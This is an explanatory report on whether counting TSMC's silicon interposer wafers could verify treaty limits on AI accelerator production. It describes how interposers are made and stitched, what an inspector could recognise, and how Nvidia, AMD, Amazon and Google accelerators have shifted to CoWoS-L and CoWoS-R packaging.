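# Counting silicon interposers to verify limits on AI chip production

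## What is a silicon interposer, and why would an AI agreement count them?

A silicon interposer is a thin piece of silicon that carries wiring and vertical connections but no transistors. It connects the processor to the memory inside an AI accelerator, the type of chip that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses interposers in a family of products called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS. Volume production began in 2012, and demand grew further after generative AI arrived in late 2022, according to TSMC's product page, *CoWoS*. CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to industry estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group models the supply of chip components.

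Some proposed international agreements on AI would limit how much computing power anyone may use, and the parties would want to know how many accelerators exist. Counting interposers might help them find out. Factories make interposers on silicon wafers, which they have to count anyway. A government could declare how many interposer wafers its factories start each month, and inspectors could check the declaration. Whether that number would track accelerator production depends first on how manufacturers assemble accelerators.

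### From wafer to package

Production of the H100, an accelerator from the American company Nvidia, begins at TSMC. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes wafers to other companies' designs. A wafer is a disc of silicon 12 inches (300 mm) across, and each blank wafer that enters the production line counts as one wafer start. The foundry builds transistors and wiring on the wafer in a grid of identical rectangles. Each rectangle, once cut out, is a logic die, the part of the accelerator that does the computing. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing the finished wafer and cutting it up.

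The memory, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM, comes from three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It consists of several memory dies stacked on a base die and connected by copper-filled holes that run vertically through the silicon. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it.

Interposers are made on separate wafers from the logic dies. Since an interposer has no transistors, a foundry can make it with much older technology than a logic die requires. *Occamy* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research processor whose two logic dies use a 12-nanometre process, while its interposer, Hedwig, uses a 65-nanometre process from several generations earlier.

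Next, the packaging line bonds the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side onto the interposer, which gives "chip on wafer", according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. It then uses larger solder bumps to mount this assembly on a package substrate, a small board with coarser wiring that leads out to the rest of the computer. This sequence gives the process its name, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, and the finished unit is called the package. TSMC does much of this work itself, but specialist packaging houses also assemble and test chips for other companies. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks in Epoch AI's model. A failure during these steps can ruin the logic die and the memory along with the interposer, so the number of interposers a factory starts will always exceed the number of accelerators it ships.

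### Why the memory needs such fine wiring

HBM is fast because it has so many connections. A stack exchanges data with the logic die over 1,024 signal lines at once, and the newer HBM4E doubles the number of connections, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Every line leaves the memory through a metal contact on its underside, so all the contacts have to fit in that area.

The number of contacts that fit depends on their pitch, the distance from the centre of one contact to the centre of the next. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging many small dies in one package, gives the usual range for each kind of joint. The last column below is calculated from the pitch, assuming the contacts form a square grid.

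| Joint | Pitch | Contacts per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Die to silicon interposer | 30–60 µm | about 280–1,100 |
| Die or interposer to package substrate | 150–200 µm | 25–44 |
| Package substrate to circuit board | 500–1,000 µm | 1–4 |

At a pitch of 45 µm, 1,024 signal contacts occupy about 2 mm². At 150 µm, the finest pitch that the table gives for a substrate, they would occupy 23 mm², not counting contacts for power. Each memory stack needs this area at both ends of its link to the accelerator. *PlaceIT* (2025), another study of links between dies, finds a similar ratio, with the finer contacts allowing about ten times as many wires between neighbouring dies as a package substrate alone.

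HBM requires fine wiring, but the wiring doesn't have to run through a continuous sheet of silicon. That is the oldest of TSMC's methods, used in the original CoWoS-S. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies meet. CoWoS-R, which TSMC has produced in volume since 2023, joins logic to HBM through layers of polymer and copper with lines 2 µm wide. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) found that an organic interposer's contacts were too far apart for the HBM of the time, but that result depends on the 110 µm pitch it assumed for organic material.

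### Why count accelerators at all?

The computing used to train an AI model is roughly the number of accelerators multiplied by their speed and running time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases a draft treaty on this relation. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and puts runs above 10²² under supervision. By the paper's calculation, sixteen H100 accelerators would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one. At the same efficiency, 1,600 H100s would reach the higher limit in about a week. A state that hid that many could therefore break the prohibition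 very quickly, and the other parties will want evidence that nobody has done so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists, as a separate goal, verifying that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

One way to get such evidence is to look for the buildings. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well this works for smaller and smaller sites. Satellites can identify sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. An image classifier they rely on found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like those of any shop or office. These limits assume that owners hide nothing. If owners try to hide sites,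 Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. They concede that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

More exotic hiding places seem to matter less. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that the seabed is an unlikely site for a large secret cluster, mainly because big training runs need constant hands-on network repairs. This is only limited reassurance, since they consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings easier options.

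*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from production onward and treating the search for data centres as a supplement. The main reason is that a violator need not build one big site, because developers are learning to spread a training run over several locations. Twenty clusters of 5,000 accelerators might do the work of a single cluster of 100,000, and each would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI, so inspectors who started from buildings would spend their time on irrelevant ones, some of which house classified government networks. Chip production is more concentrated. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) attributes about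 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips to TSMC alone. But China has a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

A production total is useful even after the chips have been dispersed, because it limits how many anyone can be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate this limit by subtracting the chips that can be traced from the total. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for, and no hidden cluster can be larger than that. This limit is very high, more than 600 times the 1,600 accelerators in the example above. Part of the problem is that the total is itself an estimate, since Epoch AI has to infer chip volumes from companies' revenue and likely prices. Declared and audited production figures would at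 least replace that estimate with a count.

A count at the factory also does not depend on honest customers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, recounts that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A full count of TSMC's logic wafers would have included those chips whatever name was on the order, but a count of interposers would have included them only if they went to a packaging line that used declared interposers.

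Scher and colleagues are clear that a count of new production leaves out accelerators already made. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so their draft also obliges governments to find existing chips.

### What the draft agreement would monitor

Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility. The monitoring would cover fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would have to stop wherever monitoring proved infeasible. The treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no party builds up the capacity to race ahead after leaving the agreement. A reliable count would matter most for this cap, because the treaty would then directly limit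 the number of chips produced.

The draft does not mention interposers, and it leaves the definitions of facilities and hardware, and the monitoring methods, to an annex that nobody has written. The draft's definition of "advanced computer chips" would exclude interposers like Hedwig, because it covers only 28-nanometre and newer processes, and Hedwig uses an older 65-nanometre process. The agreement would cover an interposer factory only if the factory counted as part of "packaging" or the annex named it.

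Other published proposals are no more specific, and refer to packaging in general without singling out interposers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this draft, and found production tracking in six, inspections of chip factories in three and production caps in two. They come closest to mentioning interposers themselves when they name TSMC's CoWoS packaging among the bottlenecks that make monitoring feasible.

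Inspectors have good reason to look harder at the packaging stage, because most of its capacity goes to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. An inspector who counted advanced logic wafers would mostly be counting parts for phones and other products. The packaging line handles some 600,000 wafers, compared with more than 3 million for advanced logic, and nearly all of them carry AI chips. HBM is just as concentrated on AI, but the amount in each accelerator changes fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* gives 141 gigabytes for Nvidia's H200 and 288 for its later B300. A CoWoS-S package has one interposer regardless of how much memory sits on it.

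### The chain of claims

The idea of counting interposer wafers, then, amounts to five claims, and it needs all of them:

1. High-end accelerators need silicon interposers.
2. Few foundries make them.
3. Those foundries can declare how many interposer wafers they start.
4. Inspectors can check the declarations.
5. Other parties would notice output that nobody declared.

The claims would fail in different ways. If inspectors cannot check the declarations, the parties at least know that their count is unreliable. If a secret factory escapes notice, the declared figures are accurate but the total is too low. It would be worse if accelerators stopped needing interposers, because the count would then miss the accelerators that matter even if every declaration were honest and every audit succeeded.

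The evidence so far supports the claim about foundries better than the claim about need. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield, but their finding covers the whole packaging process, and making the interposer alone is easier. The claim about need is weaker because TSMC offers CoWoS-S only for interposers up to about 2,700 mm² and recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R for anything larger. As designers move to bigger packages, the number of interposer wafers could fall while accelerator output rises.

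## How is a large silicon interposer made, and what marks it out from other wafers?

The size limit of CoWoS-S, about 2,700 mm², comes largely from lithography, the step that prints patterns onto a wafer. A lithography scanner normally exposes only about 830 mm² at a time, so a foundry has to join several exposures to print the wiring of a larger interposer. Relatively few products require this, which could help an inspector recognise an interposer wafer. Most of the other steps are ordinary chipmaking without the transistors, and many fabs know how to do them.

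### Vias, wiring and capacitors

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe how a foundry makes a CoWoS-S interposer. The foundry starts with a blank wafer and makes the through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections that will carry power and signals between the package substrate and the chips on top. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and prints the positions of the holes. It then uses a plasma to cut narrow holes into the silicon, a process called deep reactive ion etching. The foundry lines the holes with an insulator to keep current from leaking into the silicon, adds a barrier layer of titanium or tantalum and a thin seed layer of copper, and fills the rest of each hole with copper by electroplating. The holes stop partway through the wafer, so the copper does not reach the back yet.

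Etching limits how deep a via can be relative to its width. *Development of silicon interposer* (2022), which concerns an interposer for a light detector, gives a typical maximum depth of ten times the width. A finished CoWoS interposer is about 100 µm thick, so its vias have to be at least 10 µm wide. An early CoWoS product, a configurable chip from Xilinx, had vias 12 µm wide and spaced 180 µm apart (Lakka, *Xilinx SSI Technology Concept to Silicon Development Overview*, 2012). On a full square grid, that spacing would put about 24,000 vias in the product's 775 mm² interposer. A thicker interposer would need wider vias, which fail more often and are harder to fill.

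The wiring goes on top of the vias. The foundry covers the wafer with an insulator, etches trenches for the wires, plates copper over the whole surface and polishes it back until copper remains only in the trenches. Chipmakers call this damascene wiring. In the dual damascene version, the foundry also etches small holes down to the layer below and fills the holes and trenches together. It repeats the procedure for each layer; Lakka's interposer has four. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, gives a minimum of 0.8 µm for both the lines and the gaps of the dual damascene wiring in the company's silicon bridges. TSMC matches the wiring it offers for bridges to that of CoWoS-S.

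Many interposers also contain deep trench capacitors. When a processor suddenly draws more current, its supply voltage dips, and a nearby capacitor can supply charge until the voltage recovers. The foundry etches deep trenches and builds the capacitor on their walls, which provide far more surface than the flat silicon above. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Integrated Deep Trench Capacitor in Si Interposer for CoWoS Heterogeneous Integration*, reached 340 nanofarads per mm² and 68 microfarads per interposer, which implies about 200 mm² of capacitors. The voltage dip was 0.45 times that of an equivalent package without the capacitors, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Digs Trenches In Search Of Higher Performance*. The same article explains that a foundry can make the trenches before the vias, in which case heat from the via process can harm the capacitors, or after them, in which case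 it has to stop the vias' copper from protruding. Hu and colleagues describe a newer capacitor that stores 1,100 nanofarads per mm², but TSMC limits the capacitors on any one piece of silicon to about 300 mm² because a larger area would lower the yield, the share of pieces that work.

Last, the foundry forms metal pads on the top wiring layer and plates small copper pillars onto them, each capped with solder. The chips will attach to these pillars, called microbumps.

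### Attaching the chips and thinning the wafer

The interposer wafer stays whole while the packaging line puts chips on it. A machine places tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the microbumps, and an oven melts the solder to join them. The line then fills the gaps under the chips with resin, moulds more resin around them and polishes the top flat.

The manufacturer waits until this point to turn the wafer over and grind the back to expose the vias. A standard wafer is 775 µm thick, so grinding it to about 100 µm removes almost seven-eighths of the silicon. *Development of silicon interposer* gives a tolerance of only 2 µm for the remaining silicon's thickness across the whole wafer. The chips and resin often make the thinned wafer stiff enough to handle without a supporting carrier wafer. The manufacturer then adds larger solder bumps to the back, saws the wafer into individual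 assemblies and mounts each on a package substrate.

Because the wafer is sawn so late, a single record can cover it from blank silicon to a finished layer of chips. Anyone who wants to examine the wiring has to do so before the chips go on, because chips and resin cover the interposer's front by the time it reaches its final thickness.

### Why "65 nm" is the wrong description

People in the industry often call interposers 65 nm chips. Lakka's slides, an early example, have the label "65nm Generation" a few lines above a note that the interposer has no transistors. Patel and colleagues reject the description because a process generation such as 65 nm is a way of making transistors and the wiring that serves them, and an interposer has only the wiring. They allow at most a loose resemblance to the metal layers of an old process. The wires in Lakka's interposer repeat every 2 µm, about thirty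 times 65 nm. In *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, another TSMC paper from 2023, Hou, Lee and colleagues state that the interposer carries no "functional circuits".

The correction widens the set of fabs that could make interposers. A fab needs deep silicon etching, copper plating, polishing and a scanner that prints lines somewhat under 1 µm wide. It needs neither extreme-ultraviolet lithography nor the steps that form transistors. A foundry that already makes chips with copper wiring on 300 mm wafers has most of this equipment, whether its newest process is 65 nm or 5 nm.

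Packaging houses have not traditionally fabricated wafers. In 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that ASE and Amkor, two of the largest, had to buy interposers or bridges from a foundry such as UMC. The line between packaging and wafer fabrication is becoming less clear, however. Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D chip packaging* describes TSMC's own packaging plants as full of wafer-fab equipment and puts their usual cost above $3 billion.

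The correction also affects how a treaty should define an interposer. An interposer has no transistors, so whether it meets the draft treaty's 28 nm threshold depends on the label its manufacturer chooses. An annex could instead define an interposer as a piece of silicon above a stated area, with copper vias and fine wiring but no transistors.

### Joining exposures

A mask, also called a reticle, is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. The scanner projects this pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size, then moves to the next position and exposes it again. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Hu and colleagues count 25.52 by 32.52 mm as usable, which gives the 830 mm² that TSMC calls one reticle. On an ordinary wafer, no wires cross from one exposure to the next, because a saw will later cut between them. An interposer larger than one exposure needs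 wires that do cross, and the foundry makes them by mask stitching.

*Large Area Interposer Lithography* (Flack, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) explains the method for a 50 by 50 mm interposer. The designer splits the interposer into top and bottom halves, each small enough for one exposure. The lithography tool prints a row of top halves, then a row of bottom halves directly below, and repeats this down the wafer. The two exposures overlap slightly so that the ends of the wires merge.

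The exposures must line up accurately where they meet. Flack and colleagues made a test interposer of 44 by 44 mm in two exposures and measured what happened to copper lines at the seam. The lines joined cleanly with an overlap of 0.5 µm, bulged with an overlap of 1 µm, and narrowed with a gap of 0.5 µm. A large enough overlap would short-circuit neighbouring wires, and a large enough gap would break a wire. A sideways error of 0.5 µm left the lines intact but narrowed the spaces between them. As a starting point, the team proposed keeping sideways errors within 20 percent of the line width, or 0.3 µm for their finest lines of 1.5 µm. For TSMC's 0.8 µm lines, the same rule would allow only 0.16 µm. In simulations, tapered line ends allowed a 25 percent wider range of overlap than square ones. The team checked its copper test lines for breaks and shorts only by eye and left electrical tests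 for later, but TSMC's stitched products have since shown that the method works in volume.

Two exposures side by side can pattern an interposer of about 1,700 mm². For one of 2,500 mm², TSMC needs four masks, even though the area is three times that of the usable field, because of the field's shape. Hu and colleagues built a test package, using bridges, whose interposer measures 43 by 58 mm. Any division of that interposer into three rectangles leaves at least one piece 43 mm long or more, which is too long for the field. Dividing it into quarters gives pieces of 21.5 by 29 mm, which fit easily.

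Interposers have grown along with the number of memory stacks they carry. The 2012 Xilinx interposer that Lakka describes fit within one exposure field. WikiChip lists the interposer in Nvidia's P100 at 1,200 mm², and Shilov (2020), in *TSMC & Broadcom Develop 1,700 mm2 CoWoS Interposer*, reported one that covers two fields. TSMC presented a 2,500 mm² interposer at a conference in 2021.

| Year | Product or developer | Interposer area | Fields of 830 mm² | HBM stacks |
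|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Xilinx Virtex-7 2000T | 775 mm² | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2016 | Nvidia P100 | 1,200 mm² | 1.4 | 4 |
| 2020 | TSMC and Broadcom | 1,700 mm² | 2.0 | 6 |
| 2021 | TSMC | 2,500 mm² | 3.0 | 8 |

The area more than tripled in nine years but has grown little since.

### Why four fields are so hard

Hu and colleagues call a silicon interposer of four fields or more "extremely challenging". Part of the difficulty is geometric. Four full exposures in a two-by-two block cover 51 by 65 mm, or 3,320 mm², so an interposer of that size would use their entire area, even before allowing for overlap. A longer interposer needs more exposures, and the number of seams grows faster than the area. A block of *m* by *n* exposures has *m*(*n* − 1) + *n*(*m* − 1) seams, which gives one seam for two exposures, four for four and seven for six. Sixteen exposures have 24 seams on every layer. *Extremely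 Large Area (88 mm X 88 mm) Superconducting Integrated Circuit (ELASIC)* (2023) gives the same number and reports a change of method to avoid most of those seams.

Stitching also takes scanner time. 3D InCites' *Lithography challenges 2.5D interposer manufacturing* (2014) compared two exposure tools on a 35 by 35 mm interposer. The tool with the smaller field needed twice as many exposures per wafer and incurred a "substantial time penalty" for aligning and stitching them. When the parts of the pattern are on separate masks, the scanner also has to change masks within each layer. Hu and colleagues expect a heavy loss of throughput beyond four masks.

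Yield also falls as interposers get larger. If defects land at random and 95 percent of one-field interposers escape them, about 86 percent of three-field interposers and 81 percent of four-field ones would be good. Each wafer also holds fewer of the larger interposers, so each defect wastes more of the wafer. Hou and colleagues, who want a near-perfect yield, also point out a mechanical problem. Silicon and the package substrate expand by different amounts when heated, and the strain on the joints grows with their distance from the centre.

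Hu and colleagues make these points in a paper introducing CoWoS-L, which needs no mask stitching, so they had reason to stress the older design's drawbacks. But TSMC currently offers CoWoS-S only up to 3.3 fields, which is consistent with their account. Both TSMC papers treat a silicon interposer of about 3,300 mm² as possible. The obstacles are mostly cost and output, and a government that cared little about either could probably go further than TSMC has chosen to.

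### Scanners with a wider field

A scanner with a larger field could remove the seams. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML shipped its first such scanner for advanced packaging, the *TWINSCAN XT:260*. It reduces the mask pattern by a factor of two instead of four, which doubles the field in each direction to 52 by 66 mm. That is 3,432 mm², enough for TSMC's four-field interposer in a single exposure. The Japanese company Canon had a comparable machine earlier, although it exposes each whole field at once instead of scanning across it. Canon (2022) gives its field as 52 by 68 mm.

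Wide-field lenses print coarser lines because it is hard to build a lens with both a wide field and a large numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The narrowest line a lens can print is roughly *kλ*/NA, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *k* depends on the rest of the process. ASML's machine uses 365 nm light and reaches an NA of 0.35, so its best resolution of 400 nm corresponds to a *k* of about 0.38. Canon's machine prints 800 nm lines.

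The coarser resolution of wide-field machines matters little for interposers. TSMC's finest dual damascene lines are 0.8 µm wide, which is the narrowest Canon's machine can print and twice the narrowest ASML's can. Line width would be a serious obstacle only if designers wanted wires well under half a micrometre. A foundry can also combine different kinds of machine. The ELASIC team printed the fine parts of its superconducting circuit in fields of 22 by 22 mm, then used a wide-field machine to connect four of them at a time.

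Wider exposure fields do not reduce random defects or thermal strain, or fit more interposers on a wafer, so TSMC would still have its other reasons for preferring bridges. Foundries can also stitch wide fields together to make even larger packages. Canon's machine combines four exposures into an area of 100 by 100 mm, and Chip Scale Review (2021) illustrates the same technique with four fields of 35 by 35 mm.

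Tom's Hardware expected chipmakers to need some time to work ASML's scanner into their processes, but more such machines are likely. ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, told Reuters that the company would work on packaging equipment and larger exposure fields, according to All About Industries' *ASML aims at advanced packaging chiplet stacking and bonding*. A verification scheme that identified large interposers by their seams could therefore go out of date quickly.

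### What an inspector could recognise

A large interposer leaves traces in several places:

- On the wafer, an inspector could look for copper vias roughly 10 µm wide, fine wiring above them and no transistors. The repeated pattern would be larger than 830 mm², possibly with seams where wires cross from one exposure to the next. An interposer for an accelerator would also have blocks of microbumps that match the contacts of HBM stacks.
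- The mask set would contain partial patterns whose wires continue from one to another, and no patterns for transistor layers.
- Process records would show deep silicon etching and copper plating, exposures that alternate between partial patterns, and delivery of whole wafers to a packaging line.

The seams can be hard to see. Flack and colleagues had to draw a line on their microscope image of a well-made seam to show where it was. Electron-beam measurement can reveal more. In *Massive e-beam metrology characterization of reticle stitching boundaries*, IBM researchers deliberately shifted, enlarged and rotated one pattern relative to the other, then measured these errors at the seam. If the fab let inspectors see the design files, they could more easily look for partial patterns there.

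Counting masks is unreliable, because one mask can hold several partial patterns. Flack and colleagues put both halves of their interposer on the same mask. *Characterization of passive CMOS sensors with RD53A pixel modules* (2021) describes a similar method at the Italian foundry LFoundry, which puts all the building blocks of a large sensor on one mask and programs the lithography tool to select the block it needs. The size of the pattern on the mask can also mislead, because a field of 26 by 33 mm at fourfold reduction and one of 52 by 66 mm at twofold reduction both need a pattern of 104 by 132 mm. An inspector would have to know which scanner the fab used, so the exposure program is better evidence than the masks alone.

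Many other products share some of these features, most commonly stitching. Physicists working on the ALICE detector at CERN have made a stitched sensor of 1.4 by 25.9 cm and thinned it to 50 µm, according to *Characterisation of the first wafer-scale prototype for the ALICE ITS3 upgrade* (2025). At about 3,600 mm², it is larger than any CoWoS-S interposer and half as thick. It is still easy to tell from an interposer because it has rows of pixels with their own control and readout circuits, as described in *Yield and performance validation of the Monolithic Stitched Sensor (MOSS)* (2025). Makers of large camera sensors also use stitching, although Canon's *FPA-5550iX Stepper*, with a field of 50 by 50 mm, would let them avoid it. The American company Cerebras stitches processors that fill most of a wafer, with the same small overlaps between exposures, according to *Network Design for Wafer-Scale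 Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026). Unlike interposers, these processors are full of transistors.

Photonics is a harder case because some photonic parts are also interposers. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) models a computer in which processors and memory sit on an interposer as large as a 300 mm wafer. Light travels between them through stitched silicon nitride channels. A definition that required copper wiring between chips might miss this kind of interposer, even though the interposer would connect AI processors.

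Stitching will probably become more common in ordinary chipmaking too. The newest extreme-ultraviolet scanners, called High-NA, have half the exposure field of earlier ones, so the IBM researchers expect large logic chips to need it. *Multi-reticle stitching*, another IBM paper, already lists server, optical and quantum products among the uses of stitching.

The pads for HBM are more specific to accelerators but not conclusive either. WikiChip Fuse shows an Intel network switch chip that combines 7 nm logic with HBM on a CoWoS interposer, and also lists ordinary processors among CoWoS products. Deep trench capacitors are even weaker evidence, because TSMC also makes them as separate dies to place under the processors in CoWoS-L packages.

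Silicon bridges are the product most easily mistaken for silicon interposers. Hu and colleagues describe bridges with the same vias, submicrometre copper wiring and trench capacitors as an interposer, and TSMC makes them on the same 300 mm wafers. The etching and plating records for the two could look nearly identical, so an inspector would have to tell them apart by the size of the repeated pattern. A bridge fits comfortably inside one exposure, and the test package that Hu and colleagues built contained more than ten of them.

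## Which AI accelerators still use a large silicon interposer?

Nvidia's H100 sits on one continuous silicon interposer, as does AMD's MI350 series. Their successors use CoWoS-L instead, in which small silicon bridges carry the fine wiring. Amazon's accelerators have neither a silicon interposer nor silicon bridges. The first claim in the chain, that high-end accelerators need silicon interposers, therefore describes older products better than current ones. A declaration could still cover most accelerators if its definition of what to count were changed to include bridges.

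### How TSMC builds CoWoS-L

CoWoS-L still has an interposer, but it is made of resin with pieces of silicon inside. In the process Hu and colleagues describe, the packaging line first forms copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer. These posts will carry power and signals vertically, as TSVs do in a silicon interposer. The line then places silicon bridges that have passed testing among the posts, fills the gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface flat. On top it adds a redistribution layer (RDL), copper wiring that links the posts and bridges to the microbumps above. The logic dies and HBM stacks go onto this layer, and the line moulds more resin around them. Finally, it adds a second RDL to the underside, followed by the solder bumps that will connect to the package substrate.

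TSMC has bridges with submicrometre wiring and also a version with 2 µm wires plated in polymer. This second version keeps the TSVs, but its wiring is no finer than that of CoWoS-R.

This design needs no mask stitching because the submicrometre wires are all inside the bridges, and each bridge fits in one exposure. The RDLs extend across the whole interposer, but their wires are wider and tolerate larger alignment errors. In a test package that Hou and colleagues built, the underside wiring has lines and gaps of 11 µm. A misalignment of 0.5 µm, which would be serious for the finest wires, is less than 5 percent of that width.

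Bridges have other advantages. A defect ruins one bridge instead of a whole interposer, and the resin absorbs some of the strain between the chips and the substrate. A package can also hold more capacitors, because TSMC's capacitor limit of about 300 mm² applies to each piece of silicon separately.

Hu and colleagues' test package, with more than ten bridges in about 2,500 mm², carried three logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The resistance of its connections did not change significantly after 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125 °C. Hou and colleagues built a larger package, with six logic dies and twelve HBM stacks above 18 bridges and an interposer of about 4,000 mm². They also built a smaller version with two logic dies, four HBM stacks and six bridges. Both versions had one bridge for each logic die or HBM stack. These were mechanical samples for studying warping and solder joints,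 so they provide little evidence of how well such a package would compute.

Published interposer areas can include resin as well as silicon, so a treaty limit based on them would cover both. Hou and colleagues measure the interposer as the rectangle around the top chips plus a 1 mm margin. The silicon bridges fill only part of that rectangle, while the wiring layers extend beyond it to cover the whole 91 by 91 mm package, or about 8,300 mm².

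*EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Intel joined two dies, each about one exposure field in area, with a single silicon bridge of 3 by 18 mm, or 54 mm². A continuous interposer under both dies would take more than 1,600 mm² of silicon. The saving would be somewhat smaller in an accelerator, which needs more bridges to reach its memory.

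### CoWoS-R and Amazon's accelerators

CoWoS-R does all the wiring in copper and polymer. Amazon is its main user among the large designers. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that the interposer in the Trainium2 and Trainium3 has six layers of copper wiring, costs much less than a silicon one and bends more easily under stress. Each package contains two separate CoWoS-R assemblies, and the two logic dies communicate through the package substrate, so Amazon avoids the large interposer that the dies and their memory would otherwise share.

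The Trainium interposers contain thousands of tiny passive silicon components that steady the supply voltage and help with the densest connections. Only a very broad definition of "interposer" or "bridge" would include these components.

CoWoS-R interposers can also be large. Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC test package with a CoWoS-R interposer of 3.3 exposure fields, as big as the largest CoWoS-S, carrying four logic dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC chose CoWoS-R partly because it tolerates warping. But the experiment tested liquid cooling using heaters in the logic dies, so it doesn't show whether polymer wiring could serve eight stacks at full speed.

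Newer memory makes that harder because it needs more connections. The HBM4 in AMD's latest accelerator has 2,048 signal lines per stack, twice as many as before, according to AMD. Marvell, an American chip designer, has proposed a custom base die for the HBM stack that needs only 1,024 channels, each running at 32 gigabits per second. It shortens the connections from 6.5 to 1.5 mm and works with an organic interposer whose lines are 2 µm wide. Samsung, by contrast, has designed an eight-layer silicon interposer for HBM4E, the next version of the memory. Both proposals appeared at the same 2026 packaging conference, and it is too early to say that either material will displace the other.

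### Package types in current accelerators

TSMC offers CoWoS-S only up to 3.3 exposure fields, so any larger package it makes is very unlikely to contain a single silicon interposer. Size alone doesn't show whether a smaller package contains one. Amazon's assemblies, for example, are about one exposure field each, well within the range of CoWoS-S, but they use CoWoS-R.

In January 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, used CoWoS-S, that its successor Blackwell would largely use the newer CoWoS-L, and that Nvidia would convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L (Taipei Times, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists the Blackwell B200 and B300 as CoWoS-L.

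AMD switched to bridges later. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes the change to the exposure limits on large interposers and to the bigger packages that bridges allow. The MI455X has twelve HBM stacks, while the MI355X has eight, the same number that TSMC fitted on its 2,500 mm² silicon interposer.

The evidence on Google is less consistent. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* says that Google used CoWoS-S for earlier versions of its accelerator, the TPU, and CoWoS-L for the seventh and eighth generations. Wccftech's *Google TPU may deliver impressive performance* says the seventh generation uses a silicon interposer. The first account is probably right, because it distinguishes between the versions of CoWoS, while trade reports often call all of them silicon interposers. For example, I-Connect007 cites a TrendForce analysis that says CoWoS-L incorporates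 a silicon interposer. A declaration form that used the term "silicon interposer" without defining it could cause the same confusion.

Broadcom designs accelerators with other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* names it as the likely designer of Google's current training chip, the TPU 8t. Broadcom also offers customers a way to stack logic dies vertically. According to TechPowerUp, its first product of this kind has six HBM stacks and uses CoWoS. The package could be CoWoS-S, because six HBM stacks fit on a moderately sized silicon interposer. Stacking logic dies also fits more computing into the same area, so some designers might keep using CoWoS-S for longer than the trend in package sizes suggests.

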